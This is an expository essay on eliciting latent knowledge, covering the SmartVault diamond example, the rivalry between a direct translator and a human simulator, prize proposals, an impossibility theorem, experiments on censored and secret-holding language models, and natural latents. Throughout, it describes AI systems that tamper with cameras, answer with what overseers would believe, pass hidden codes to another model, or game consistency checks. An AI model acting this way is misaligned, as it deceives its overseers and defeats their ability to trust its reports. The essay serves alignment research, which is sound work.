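If a machine's model does contain something close to a human concept, people could try to find it by labeling the cases they understand and having a program search the model for whatever fits the labels. Some researchers responding to the report on eliciting latent knowledge have argued that no such program could offer a useful guarantee of safety.

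They ask what would follow if one did. The program receives a question, such as "Is this dog healthy?", and the correct answers for a set of easy cases, E₀. It returns a rule with two guarantees. The rule never says yes when the right answer is no, and it says yes in at least one case outside E₀. Because every yes is correct, people can add the new cases to the labelled ones and run the program again. If they can always find a suitable predictive model for the next round, the set keeps growing:

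E₀ ⊂ E₁ ⊂ E₂ ⊂ …

So a guarantee that covers one small step beyond the labelled cases seems to cover very large ones too. Eventually the rule would have to classify cases the labellers never imagined. For example, a surgical robot might turn a dog into its mirror image, molecule by molecule. The dog's organs would look perfect, but it would starve because its body could not use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, however, would be as good as the original. To treat the two cases differently, the program would need information about what people want from dogs and from diamonds. The labels on easy cases don't contain that information, and the researchers conclude, without a formal proof, that the program would have no other source for it.

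Critics have attacked several steps. One points out that a rule can keep improving forever without improving much. Suppose the program has to recognise essays about astrology. In each round, it might learn only to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay. It would handle new cases each round but never learn to judge a more difficult text.

Others object to the demand that the rule never be wrong. If each new label had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that 1,000 labels were all correct would be only about 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With a realistic guarantee, people couldn't safely repeat the process without limit. This weakens the argument, but it also makes the guarantee less useful in unfamiliar cases, where people need it most.

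The rule could also return "unclear" in strange cases, and a machine could then choose only plans that clearly keep the diamond safe. The researchers reply that the rule would still have to specify which cases are strange in a way that matters. For example, moving or turning a dog is harmless, and mirroring it is just another simple geometric change, so the rule might not treat mirroring as strange.

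A further objection is that repeating the process adds no evidence, so the final conclusion must already follow from the first labels and the program's assumptions. The researchers accept this, since they use the repetition only to show how strong the original guarantee would have to be. The remaining disagreement is about how much follows from the labels and assumptions. Two concepts can agree on every labelled case and differ on the next one, and Quine's manuals for "gavagai" are a more extreme example. Yet programs do learn to tell cats from dogs from a limited number of photographs, without any guarantee, because they are built and trained in ways that favour some categories over others. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, a program that favours categories in a similar way might learn "diamond" from a few examples.

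The machine's model could also provide information, because it has learned from far more data than the labels. If that data included dogs and their owners, the model may represent what owners want for their dogs. But the program would then have to find that part of the model and recognise it as what people mean by "healthy", which is the kind of problem the program was supposed to solve.

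## The vault example: getting a machine to report what it knows

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) with the example of a machine that guards a diamond. Guarding a diamond should be easier than making diamonds, because the guard doesn't need a theory of carbon.

The diamond sits in a building called the SmartVault, which has a camera and many devices for stopping thieves. An AI system operates the devices, often in combinations too complicated for a person to follow. Its main part is a predictor, a network that takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries them out. People watch some of these forecasts and judge whether the diamond looks safe. A second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system then searches for actions whose forecasts this model rates highly.

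The search may find actions that protect the diamond, but it may also find actions that put a convincing fake on the pedestal, or a screen in front of the lens that shows a film of the diamond. The forecast videos for these tricks look just as good. More cameras would make such tricks harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want people to have to keep adding sensors faster than their own machine can fool them. They observe that the predictor must have taken the trick into account to forecast the video correctly. For example, if the screen is going to rip an hour later, the predictor has to forecast the empty pedestal behind it.

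They would therefore like to ask the predictor what happened. To do this, they attach a component called a reporter, which takes the predictor's internal activity and a question, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", and gives an answer. They can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer. For example, they might train it on a vault run by a much weaker AI system, so that any tampering is clumsy and obvious, and hope that it still answers correctly when the tampering is subtle.

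### Two reporters that pass the same training

To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which ones depend on which. The human has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor instead has a variable for every point in space, which records what is at that point.

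One possible reporter, the direct translator, goes through the predictor's points, finds the diamond and sets the human's variable to match. Another, the human simulator, takes the forecast video and works out what a person who watched it would believe. If z is the predictor's internal state, then

direct translator's answer = A(c(z))

human simulator's answer = A(h(v(z)))

Here c converts the predictor's description of the world into human terms, v(z) is the forecast video, h gives the beliefs that a person would form from a video, and A reads the answer off a description in human terms. These are the two reporters' answers to "Is the diamond in the vault?":

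| Stage | What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Nobody comes | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Training | A robber takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| Training | A robber takes it after taping a crude photograph over the lens | Obviously a photograph | No | No |
| Later | A robber takes it behind a perfect screen | The diamond | No | Yes |
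| Later | A robber swaps it for a perfect fake | The diamond | No | Yes |

Both reporters get every training case right, so nothing in the training data favours the direct translator. If the people who label the cases sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator even has an advantage, because it makes the same mistakes. And if the system uses the human simulator to choose its actions, the original problem remains, because the simulator accepts the fake and the screen.

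Christiano and colleagues work by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a possible world in which it would fail. A single coherent counterexample is enough to reject the method, even if it is unlikely, because they want something that will still work when AI systems far exceed human abilities. They do not predict that training would produce the human simulator. Their counterexamples show that a method is not guaranteed to work, but give little indication of how often it would fail in practice. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

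### Better training data

The builder's first idea is to add cases where the video misleads people but somebody knows the truth. One person operates the vault and tries to fool the others. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observers check numbers 12, 17 and 90 and conclude that nothing is wrong. Since the operator provides the correct label, a reporter that imitates the observers will get this case wrong.

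The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter gets the new cases right but fails when the AI system exploits something no human could have thought of, such as an unknown physical effect in the camera's transistors.

The builder could next use AI assistants to speed up science, so that operators can invent tricks that rely on new discoveries. But a network may learn to predict something with much less computing power than it takes to help people understand it. Christiano and colleagues compare a program that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second could take far more computing power to train. If so, the predictor will have learned things that even the best-informed operators have not, and a reporter that simulates those operators will pass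 the training.

Finally, the builder could skip the science and have a program search for the changes to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions. If the changes added an account of transistors and kept "diamond" and "robber", people could use the improved model to label harder cases. But the model that predicts best might contain neither concept. People who adopted it could predict every pixel of the video and still be unable to say whether the diamond was there. The builder would then face an ontology mismatch, and collecting more labels wouldn't help until somebody could say what the labels should be.

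### Penalising the human simulator

When two reporters do equally well in training, a training method can still favour one because of how that reporter works. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about everything in the video, while the direct translator needs only the function c, so a penalty on complexity would seem to favour the direct translator.

The penalty selects the direct translator only while c is shorter than h. If h takes 100,000 lines of code and c takes 1,000, it selects the direct translator. A larger predictor with stranger concepts might need a c of a million lines, but h would stay the same length because it depends only on how people think. The penalty would then select the human simulator. Asking the reporter only about diamonds shortens c, but not necessarily by enough.

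A penalty on computing time looks more promising, because the direct translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, whereas the human simulator has to reason from the video. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables, even looking something up could be slow, and the reasoning people need for the training cases may be fairly easy. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether anyone could design training cases hard enough to give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

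Another penalty uses the order in which the predictor works things out. The predictor may establish that a robber took the diamond well before it has computed the whole video. The direct translator can answer at that point, but the human simulator must wait for the video, so the builder penalises reporters that rely on late results. The breaker then imagines a robber who first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the robber controls the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe remains uncertain. A reporter that answers as soon as it knows either what is true or what people will believe can finish before the direct translator, and in this case its answer is wrong.

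People could also compare the reporter's answers across similar cases and might notice that it reports tampering in exactly the cases where a person could have spotted it. A reporter trained to pass such checks could learn to give answers that are consistent rather than true, though Christiano and colleagues admit that this counterexample is "very far from watertight". Keeping many false stories consistent might take more work than translating.

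### Rewarding varied answers, and other prize entries

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the ELK report, offered prizes for new proposals. Its *ELK prize results* record 197 entries, 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total.

The human simulator gives the same answer for a safe diamond and a perfect film of one, because the video is the same, while the direct translator gives different answers. One group of entrants started from this difference and proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or depend more on the predictor's internal state.

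A reporter can earn this reward without translating anything. Suppose a person watching the video would think the diamond is 95% likely to be safe. The reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers, answer "yes" 95% of the time and "no" 5% of the time, and keep its other answers consistent with that one. Its answers then vary and depend on the predictor's state. But it would report about 50 of a thousand thefts hidden behind a perfect screen, and raise about 50 false alarms on a thousand nights without a theft.

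Other entrants wanted the answers to be useful as well as varied. They proposed giving the answers to a second AI system that tries to guess the predictor's activity, and rewarding the reporter when the second system guesses well. But the two systems could develop a code. The reporter might pass on information through its choice of words, or through its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Entrants found ways to block the simplest codes, but the Alignment Research Center thought subtler ones could survive.

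Sam Marks's entry used a series of thefts in which the robber puts up the screen faster each time, starting at one second and halving the time with each attempt. The tenth attempt takes about two milliseconds and fits between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". Penalising sudden switches would expose the simulator, if anyone could define what counts as a small change in the world. Changes in the predictor's activity aren't a reliable measure, because if it stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" changes the activity only slightly even though the situation described is completely different.

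Some entrants proposed training a model on the judgements of increasingly careful evaluators, each given a number for how careful they are, and then asking it for the judgement of a perfect one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes something similar for language models, training them under a range of levels of oversight and hoping to draw out their knowledge of an ideal evaluator. The Alignment Research Center had already objected that a model trained this way may learn only what each real evaluator would say. Its training would then give no meaning to a number higher than any real evaluator could have.

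### The impossibility theorem

These exchanges were informal. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) expressed the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Circles stand for facts about the environment, squares for an AI agent's decisions, and diamonds for the score the agent receives in training.

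Their first example is an agent that answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects three measurements, the agent sees the measurements and gives an answer, and the answer affects its score:

sunshine → measurements → answer → score

The measurements also have an arrow to the score, since the developers can check answers about them. There is no arrow from sunshine to the score because the developers can't see whether the sun was shining, so they can't make the score depend on it directly.

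An honest answer, on their definition, is the agent's own best guess. If Y is the thing in question, the answer y is honest when, for every alternative y′,

P(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the agent observes),

where the probabilities come from the agent's model of the world. An agent that gives sunshine a probability of 0.6 and rain and fog 0.2 each is honest if it answers "sunshine", even if it is raining. Similarly, a football referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes, and so disallows a good goal, is honest but mistaken. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and true answers coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the question. It therefore makes sense to reward true answers as a way of training for honesty, as long as somebody can recognise them.

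They next add an evaluator, either a person or a program, that gives the agent a point whenever its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that scores as highly as possible will repeat those mistakes and so be dishonest. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect. Real networks seldom score as highly as possible, which leaves some room for evaluator error. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, people could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000.

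The impossibility theorem concerns an evaluator that is always right in training but would be wrong in at least one other situation. If the training method doesn't distinguish between agents that do perfectly in training, then instead of an honest agent it may produce one that simulates the evaluator.

The proof compares two ways of scoring an answer:

U = 1 if the answer is the most probable true value, and 0 otherwise

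Ũ = 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's, and 0 otherwise

In training, the evaluator is always right, so U and Ũ reward the same answers. An agent that maximises Ũ in every situation does perfectly in training, so an indifferent method may produce it. When the evaluator is wrong, this agent gives the evaluator's answer, which earns 1 under Ũ and 0 under U.

The proof is so short because it relies mostly on the assumption that training treats all perfect scorers alike. No real training method does. Training tends to find some kinds of network more readily than others, and the penalties on complexity and computing time are meant to exploit this. The theorem shows that flawless labels can't guarantee honesty by themselves, whoever or whatever provides them, but it doesn't give the probability that a method will produce the simulator.

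The theorem may also not apply to methods that look inside the agent, since it covers only feedback on behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of networks' inner workings, to provide feedback. They leave out ontology mismatch by assuming that the agent and the developers use the same variables, and so they show that the human simulator is a danger even between two minds with identical concepts. They also ask what an honest answer would be if the question were about something with no counterpart in the agent's model.

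### A linguist who can open the speaker's head

The people who train a reporter are in a similar position to Quine's linguist, because rival translations fit all the answers they can check. But the rival manuals for "gavagai" always predict the same responses from an informant, while the direct translator and the human simulator give different answers about whether a diamond is in the vault. Anyone who walks into the vault can find out which answer is wrong. So there is a fact about which reporter is correct, even if Quine was right that there is no such fact about the manuals.

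Christiano and colleagues deliberately avoid questions of Quine's kind. They want "narrow" elicitation, which covers only questions with a clear answer for anyone who understood the situation. Suppose a machine thinks in terms of constantly changing fields, and you ask it whether this is the chair you sat on a minute ago. It should say yes, even if it has no notion of a lasting object. But if the chair looks the same only because somebody has replaced it with a copy, then "nothing has happened to it" is false whether you think of chairs as objects or as series of stages.

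*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* applies something like the principle of charity to mistaken human theories. Suppose people believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the reporter should tell these people that miasma was present, because something real explains the pattern they call miasma. It should not tell them this if a murderer poisoned the guests.

Charity can go wrong when a training process applies it automatically. One critic of the ELK report argues on logical grounds that any interpretation of the predictor's activity will pass training if it makes the trainers' answers true. A large network may allow many such interpretations, including one on which "diamond" refers to whatever the network uses to represent eggs. A linguist's informants can reject her mistaken sentences, but the predictor only forecasts video and gives no sign that a translation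 is wrong.

Researchers can partly make up for this by changing the predictor's activity and watching the effects. In a prize-winning entry, Abram Demski proposed making the smallest change to the predictor's state that turns the reporter's answer about the diamond from yes to no, then letting the predictor finish its computation. A good reporter's other answers should change to match, perhaps by mentioning an open door. The Alignment Research Center replied that a bad reporter could treat part of the predictor's state as a notepad. The smallest change would then be to write "suppose the diamond is gone" on the notepad. The reporter would answer like a person asked to imagine that, and its answers would look plausible even though the notepad has nothing to do with the diamond.

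Lewis gave Karl's interpreter all the physical facts. A researcher who has compared radical interpretation with ELK finds such complete knowledge unhelpful, because the facts would have to be stated in some ontology, and choosing one is part of the problem. In the researcher's version, Alice, who has limited knowledge, tries to judge what Bob believes. She can compare his beliefs only with her own, and they need a common language for that. She can use "west" without knowing which way Bob is facing, but not "left". The researcher calls language like "left" first-person and language like "west" third-person. A predictor that has learned only to forecast its own camera is like someone who knows only words such as "left", and the reporter has to translate its forecasts into words such as "west".

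The researcher suggests doing this with a third model, which assigns probabilities both to the events people ask about and to the predictor's computations. The reporter's answer to a question about X would then be

P(X | everything the predictor computed).

If a pattern of activity in the predictor mostly occurs when a diamond has gone missing, seeing the pattern raises the probability that this one has. This inference doesn't require finding a variable that means "diamond". But the third model is hard to build. If it contains too little information, it won't capture the connection between the pattern and the theft. With too much, it may lead to conclusions about things the predictor never represented. Using people's own model of the world would amount to asking them to study the predictor and draw their own conclusions, which they were already unable to do.

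### Whether both sides must already have the concept

Another response to the ELK report argues that the problem is solvable only if the diamond is already a natural concept for both people and the predictor. Otherwise, it says, people would need to understand everything the predictor understands before they could tell a direct translator from a human simulator.

The way Christiano and colleagues decide whether a predictor "knows" something gives this some support. Among other things, they look for a feature of its computation that reliably varies with the fact in question and helps it predict. But such a feature need not be a concept. The direct translator can find the diamond by searching the predictor's points, much as a rule could count the apples in the bag from the positions of particles.

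The claim is more convincing as a warning about how people would recognise the right translation. The same response describes two ways to keep track of the footballer Lionel Messi. One uses a hidden GPS device, and the other follows news about his matches and private life. Both can tell you where he is, but a test that looked for a position that changes smoothly over time would detect only the first kind of knowledge. Many of the proposed remedies rely on tests like this. The penalty on late results, for example, assumes that the predictor works through events roughly in the order they happen. If a predictor organised its knowledge in a completely unfamiliar way, a direct translator might exist without anyone knowing how to identify it.

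### Experiments with language models

Researchers have so far mostly tested an easier problem, in which a language model fails to report something it knows and that people could easily understand. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied models that Chinese developers had trained to censor politically sensitive subjects. These models often make false statements when asked about the Tiananmen protests, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they must have the information.

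The team chose 90 questions on 12 subjects and compiled more than 1,500 facts that good answers might mention. They took the facts from an uncensored model and had a different model check them. They tried several ways of getting two censored models to tell the truth, collecting ten answers to each question. Two of the most reliable methods were showing the model 16 of its own truthful answers to unrelated questions and having it continue plain text instead of replying as an assistant. No method got rid of all the false answers. However, when the researchers asked a censored model to classify its own answers as true or false, it did nearly as well as an uncensored one.

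One of the plain texts ended with the label "Unbiased AI:", and the model continued it with what an unbiased AI system would say. The researchers got true answers by having the model simulate a better-informed speaker. This works for the Tiananmen protests because many people have written accurately about them. It would help much less with a fact that no human knows, which is the case that worries Christiano and his co-authors.

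In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), the researchers planted secrets in the models with a single round of extra training. They could extract the secrets using only the models' inputs and outputs, but warned that this might be harder with models that had more practice at keeping secrets. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues created a wider gap in knowledge. Their model could find about 71% of hard-to-spot software flaws, while a stand-in for its overseer found about 8%.

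All three experiments test whether researchers can uncover something a model conceals, and none tests an ontology mismatch. The overseer who misses a software flaw still knows what a flaw is, and in each experiment the researchers could write down the right answers in advance and grade the model against them. With a real mismatch, they would first have to decide what counts as a right answer.

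## Natural latents: when two models of the world must share a variable

Under certain conditions, the predictor's variables must determine the human ones, so a reporter is sure to have something to translate. Wentworth and Lorell proved this in September 2025 for Alice and Bob, two idealised reasoners who make the same predictions but may use different latent variables. Alice wants a latent that is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses. Wentworth and Lorell describe which latents guarantee this and call them natural.

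### The two conditions

In an earlier essay, Wentworth and Lorell imagine two artists. One draws random green and purple lines on a sheet. The other copies only the green lines and then adds random purple lines of her own. Someone who knows the green lines learns nothing more about one picture by studying the other, and either picture alone shows all the green lines. The green lines are therefore a natural latent of the two pictures.

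In general, Alice and Bob split what they observe into parts, such as the two pictures, which we can call X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ (capital lambda) satisfies mediation if the parts are independent of each other given its value:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

It satisfies redundancy if each part is enough to work out its value:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂

So if Alice loses one part, she can still recover Λ from the other. With more than two parts, a weaker version of redundancy requires only that she can recover Λ when any one part is missing. The theorem uses the stronger version, in which any single part is enough to recover Λ.

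A variable can easily satisfy one condition without the other. The whole first picture satisfies mediation because it includes the green lines, but it fails redundancy because nobody could work out its purple lines from the second picture. A single green line satisfies redundancy but fails mediation, because the other green lines still connect the two pictures. A natural latent satisfies both, so it contains everything the parts share and nothing else.

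### Why Bob's latent determines Alice's

Alice's latent is A and Bob's is B. Both must satisfy mediation, meaning that each fully explains why X₁ and X₂ are related. Only A must also satisfy redundancy.

Suppose Bob knows the value of B. By mediation, he can learn nothing more about X₂ from X₁, so he can learn nothing more about f₂(X₂) from f₁(X₁). But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal A, so learning the value of A would give him no new information about A. This is possible only if he already knows it, so A is a function of B.

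The conditions are also necessary. Bob may use X₁ itself as his latent, because once he knows X₁, observing it again gives him no more information about X₂. He may use X₂ for the same reason. For A to be a function of Bob's latent in both cases, Alice must be able to compute A from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both reasoners use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other.

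Real cases rarely satisfy the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. Let H(A | B) be the average uncertainty about A that remains for somebody who knows B, and let I(X₁; X₂ | B) be the information that one part still gives that person about the other. Then

H(A | B) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | B) + H(A | X₁) + H(A | X₂)

The first term on the right is the error in Bob's mediation, and the other two are errors in Alice's redundancy. If the mediation error is at most ε_med and each redundancy error is at most ε_red, Bob's latent leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Small errors in the conditions therefore cause only small errors in the translation.

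### Two batches of coin flips

Suppose a box contains two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time. Somebody takes a coin at random, flips it several times, and later flips it the same number of times again. X₁ and X₂ are the two batches of flips, and Alice's latent is the kind of coin.

Mediation holds exactly, because somebody who knows the kind of coin can't improve their forecast of the second batch by looking at the first. Redundancy depends on the size of the batches. Every head makes the heads-heavy coin four times as likely relative to the other, and every tail does the reverse. After three flips there are two possibilities:

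- All three flips agree (probability 0.52). The odds are 64 to 1, which leaves 0.115 bits of uncertainty.
- Two flips agree and one doesn't (probability 0.48). The odds are 4 to 1, which leaves 0.722 bits.

The average is 0.52 × 0.115 + 0.48 × 0.722 ≈ 0.41 bits, when Alice had only 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with. Larger batches do much better:

| Flips in each batch | Chance that the majority points to the wrong coin | Uncertainty after seeing one batch | Most uncertainty that Bob's latent can leave |
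|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.72 bits | 1.44 bits |
| 3 | 10.4% | 0.41 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 9 | 2.0% | 0.084 bits | 0.17 bits |
| 25 | 0.04% | 0.0017 bits | 0.0034 bits |

The last column is twice the one before it, assuming Bob's latent satisfies mediation exactly. With one flip in each batch, the theorem guarantees nothing, because the uncertainty can't exceed 1 bit anyway. With 25 flips in each batch, the kind of coin is a natural latent for practical purposes.

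Bob might never think about kinds of coin, and just use the number of heads in the first batch to forecast the second. His count satisfies mediation, so the theorem applies, and 13 or more heads out of 25 translates to the heads-heavy coin. Nobody could translate in the other direction, because the kind of coin doesn't determine the exact count.

The exact sequence of flips is a poor choice for Alice. With 25 flips in each batch, the candidates compare as follows:

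| Alice's latent | Error in mediation | Largest error in redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 0.997 bits | 0 |
| The kind of coin | 0 | 0.0017 bits |
| The exact sequence of all 50 flips | 0 | 18 bits |

The sequence satisfies mediation because it leaves nothing unexplained. But each flip has about 0.72 bits of uncertainty even for someone who knows the coin, so a person who has seen one batch still has 25 × 0.72 ≈ 18 bits of uncertainty about the other. Bob can make all of Alice's predictions without storing those 18 bits.

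Wentworth and Lorell's own example is less tidy. Their coin's bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and each batch has 1,000 flips. Neither batch is enough to determine the bias exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell consider the median of a batch, which only records whether heads or tails was more common. Seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, somebody who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

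How one divides the observations also matters. For 1,000 rolls of a loaded die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other, because 500 rolls give a great deal of information about the die's bias and a single roll gives very little.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem shows that a translation exists, but not how long it is or how to find it. Bob may use the raw contents of X₁ as his latent, in which case the translation must extract A from them. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents "still need to do the hard work" of finding out which words refer to which latents. For a network with billions of numbers, finding these matches is most of the problem of ontology identification.

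There may also be several natural latents where we look for one. A commenter on the earlier essay points out that even if "good" is a natural abstraction, "seems good but is actually bad" is one too, and a network may represent both. The human simulator in ELK relies on the same ambiguity, because what a person would believe about the diamond is also a fact about the world that a predictor can track. The commenter expects people to separate such pairs easily for "diamond" but to find it much harder for human values.

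The guarantee also assumes that Alice and Bob agree in their predictions about X₁ and X₂ and on how to divide the observations, though they may disagree about other things. A machine that guards a vault will probably forecast some events better than its owners do, and the guarantee doesn't extend to concepts that depend on those events. Redundancy can fail even if the predictions agree, as with de Blanc's lamp, which is lit half the time regardless of what is in the oven.

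Many ordinary concepts don't obviously satisfy the conditions either. Another commenter observed that nobody can tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog, a cat or an elephant. Wentworth agreed that strong redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday concepts. The weaker version, in which one atom may be missing, seems too weak, because people can recognise a dog with far more than one atom missing. He would like a condition in between, such as being able to recognise the dog from most random samples of 2% of its atoms. The obvious way to write this down fails, because in some artificial systems any 2% of the parts reveal a secret but any smaller sample reveals nothing. Each part of such a system would have to contain an enormous amount of information, so limiting how much information a part can hold might solve the problem.

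Alternatively, the parts could be whole dogs. A single dog isn't enough, since it may have lost a leg, but two random groups of 1,000 dogs should give nearly the same estimate of what dogs are like in general. One objection is that somebody must already have the concept "dog" to collect the groups. The reply in the discussion is that clustering programs solve the same circular problem. They sort animals into groups by each group's typical features, estimate those features again from the animals in the group, and repeat until the groups and features are consistent. Usually only a few solutions are consistent. Somebody still has to choose which features to measure, though, so the reply works only if most reasonable choices give the same groups.

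If the parts are the individual apples in a bag, the number of apples fails redundancy, because you can't tell from one apple how many others there are. If instead X₁ is a look into the open bag and X₂ is another look after somebody has shaken it, either look is enough to count the apples, so redundancy holds. The number still isn't a natural latent, because the apples' colours and sizes also stay the same and connect the two looks. But the proof that Bob's latent determines Alice's assumed only redundancy for hers. So if the machine that tracks particles makes the same predictions as the person about both looks, and its latents explain how the looks are related, those latents must determine the number of apples.

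Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to check whether a concept will survive a change of theory. If an old theory predicts two parts of the world correctly, and a new theory explains how they are related, then every natural latent of those parts is a function of the new theory's variables. A machine whose goal refers to such a latent would keep its goal after discovering protons if it could find the function. This wouldn't settle Quine's question about "gavagai". Wentworth and Lorell treat any two variables that carry the same information as the same latent, and a variable that records rabbits may carry the same information as one that records rabbit stages.

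### The natural abstraction hypothesis and its critics

The theorem came out of the natural abstraction hypothesis, an older idea that many kinds of mind converge on approximately the same summaries of the world. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth adds that such a summary keeps whatever information in one chunk of the world is relevant "far away", and that most human concepts are summaries of this kind.

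His early results were about information that travels a long way. In a long chain of variables, each depending only on the one before, the information about the first variable shrinks until what is left passes along the rest of the chain almost without loss. He then turned to information that a system repeats in many places. For example, you can work out how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it, but you can learn almost nothing about the rest of the gear from the jiggling of one atom. He also hoped to prove that such abstractions must have a particularly simple mathematical form, but his proof was wrong.

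Researchers who reviewed this work objected that its theorems dealt with infinite limits, while real minds use abstractions in finite systems. Wentworth agreed, and the 2025 theorem answers the objection by including error terms. The reviewers also objected that the definitions depended on how one divides the world into variables. Wentworth replied that physics provides a natural division, since things mainly affect what is near them. The reviewers weren't convinced, because physicists often use variables that combine distant things, such as the centre of mass of many particles. The 2025 theorem doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it assumes that Alice and Bob have agreed on a division.

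The theorem also suggests why minds might converge, though Wentworth and Lorell offer this only as an intuition. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a mind with limited memory has a reason to keep it and discard the rest. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, so a mind that can't rely on any single observation has a reason to track it. This argument predicts that minds will converge on information that different parts of the world share, even if it is complicated, whereas Minsky's sparseness principle predicts convergence on simple ideas. The information dogs share includes a genome of about 1.2 gigabytes. People use the concept "dog" without knowing most of what it summarises, so the argument from limited memory can't be the whole explanation.

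*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when minds share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the minds are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera won't develop the concept "blue". Even systems with the same senses may form different concepts. In a simple computer game, a player moves around a grid of six by six pixels, switching pixels between black and white, and scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can store a separate instruction for each of the 36 pixels, but one that has to be short will use the categories "top half" and "bottom half". If the points depend instead on whether a pixel lies on the outer rim, a short program will use "rim" and "middle". The essay concludes that minds need similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals to converge, and that with so many requirements,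 the hypothesis that they will converge comes close to saying that identical systems have identical concepts.

Wentworth replied that he fully accepted only the requirement of similar surroundings. He argued that different senses matter less as a mind becomes more capable, since humans can't see radio waves or infrared light but now have concepts for both. He thought that if capable minds with different goals or constraints failed to converge, this would be one of the clearest ways to refute the hypothesis. A player of the pixel game doesn't count as a capable mind, because the game requires no general ability. He expects less capable minds to use only some of the natural abstractions, but still to choose them from the same limited set.

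This makes the hypothesis bolder than the essay suggests, and in principle open to refutation. In practice, a defender could excuse any failure by saying that the mind wasn't capable enough, unless somebody specifies in advance how capable it has to be. The theorem doesn't help with the pixel grid, because the pixels start out in random colours. You can't learn anything about one part of the grid from another, so there is no shared information from which to form a natural latent. Both programs get their categories from what earns points. If many human concepts also depend mainly on what people want to do, another mind may not arrive at them from the statistics of the world alone.

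### Condensation

Natural latents also fit poorly with layered concepts. Two firs share more with each other than either shares with an acacia. A variable that contains only what all trees have in common doesn't satisfy mediation, because the firs remain statistically dependent through whatever is specific to firs. One would need a latent for firs, another for acacias and a third for what all trees share.

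Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with such layers directly. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and the answers are in notebooks, each labeled with the questions it helps to answer. The clerk must fetch every notebook labeled with any of the visitor's questions, and the aim is to carry as little text as possible. If questions about fluids and questions about animal populations both require differential equations, it helps to put the equations in their own notebook with both labels. Otherwise the clerk has to carry the equations twice when a visitor asks both questions.

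Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, works through a small case. A fair coin decides whether the topic is animals or tools. Then each of three words is one of two from that topic, "cat" or "dog" for animals and "hammer" or "saw" for tools. This makes four bits in total, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. A question about the first two words concerns only three of them, but the number of bits the clerk has to read depends on the filing:

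| Filing system | Bits read for a question about words 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| Each word stored separately, topic included | 4 |
| Topic stored once, with labels for all three words | 3 |
| Topic stored once, with labels for words 2 and 3 only | 4 |

In the last row, the notebook for the first word has to include the topic again, so the clerk reads it twice. Only the middle system is perfect, meaning that for every possible question, the clerk reads exactly as many bits as the answer contains.

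Eisenstat proved that any two perfect systems must store the same information for a particular group of questions, counting what each stores for that group together with everything it stores more broadly. Nearly perfect systems agree approximately. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents*, show that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result. The topic in Kirchner's example is a natural latent of the three words, since each word reveals it and the words are independent once it is known. Demski (2026) notes in *Condensation and Relevance* that condensation also finds a single shared latent for repeated flips of a coin with an unknown bias, which is the bias itself.

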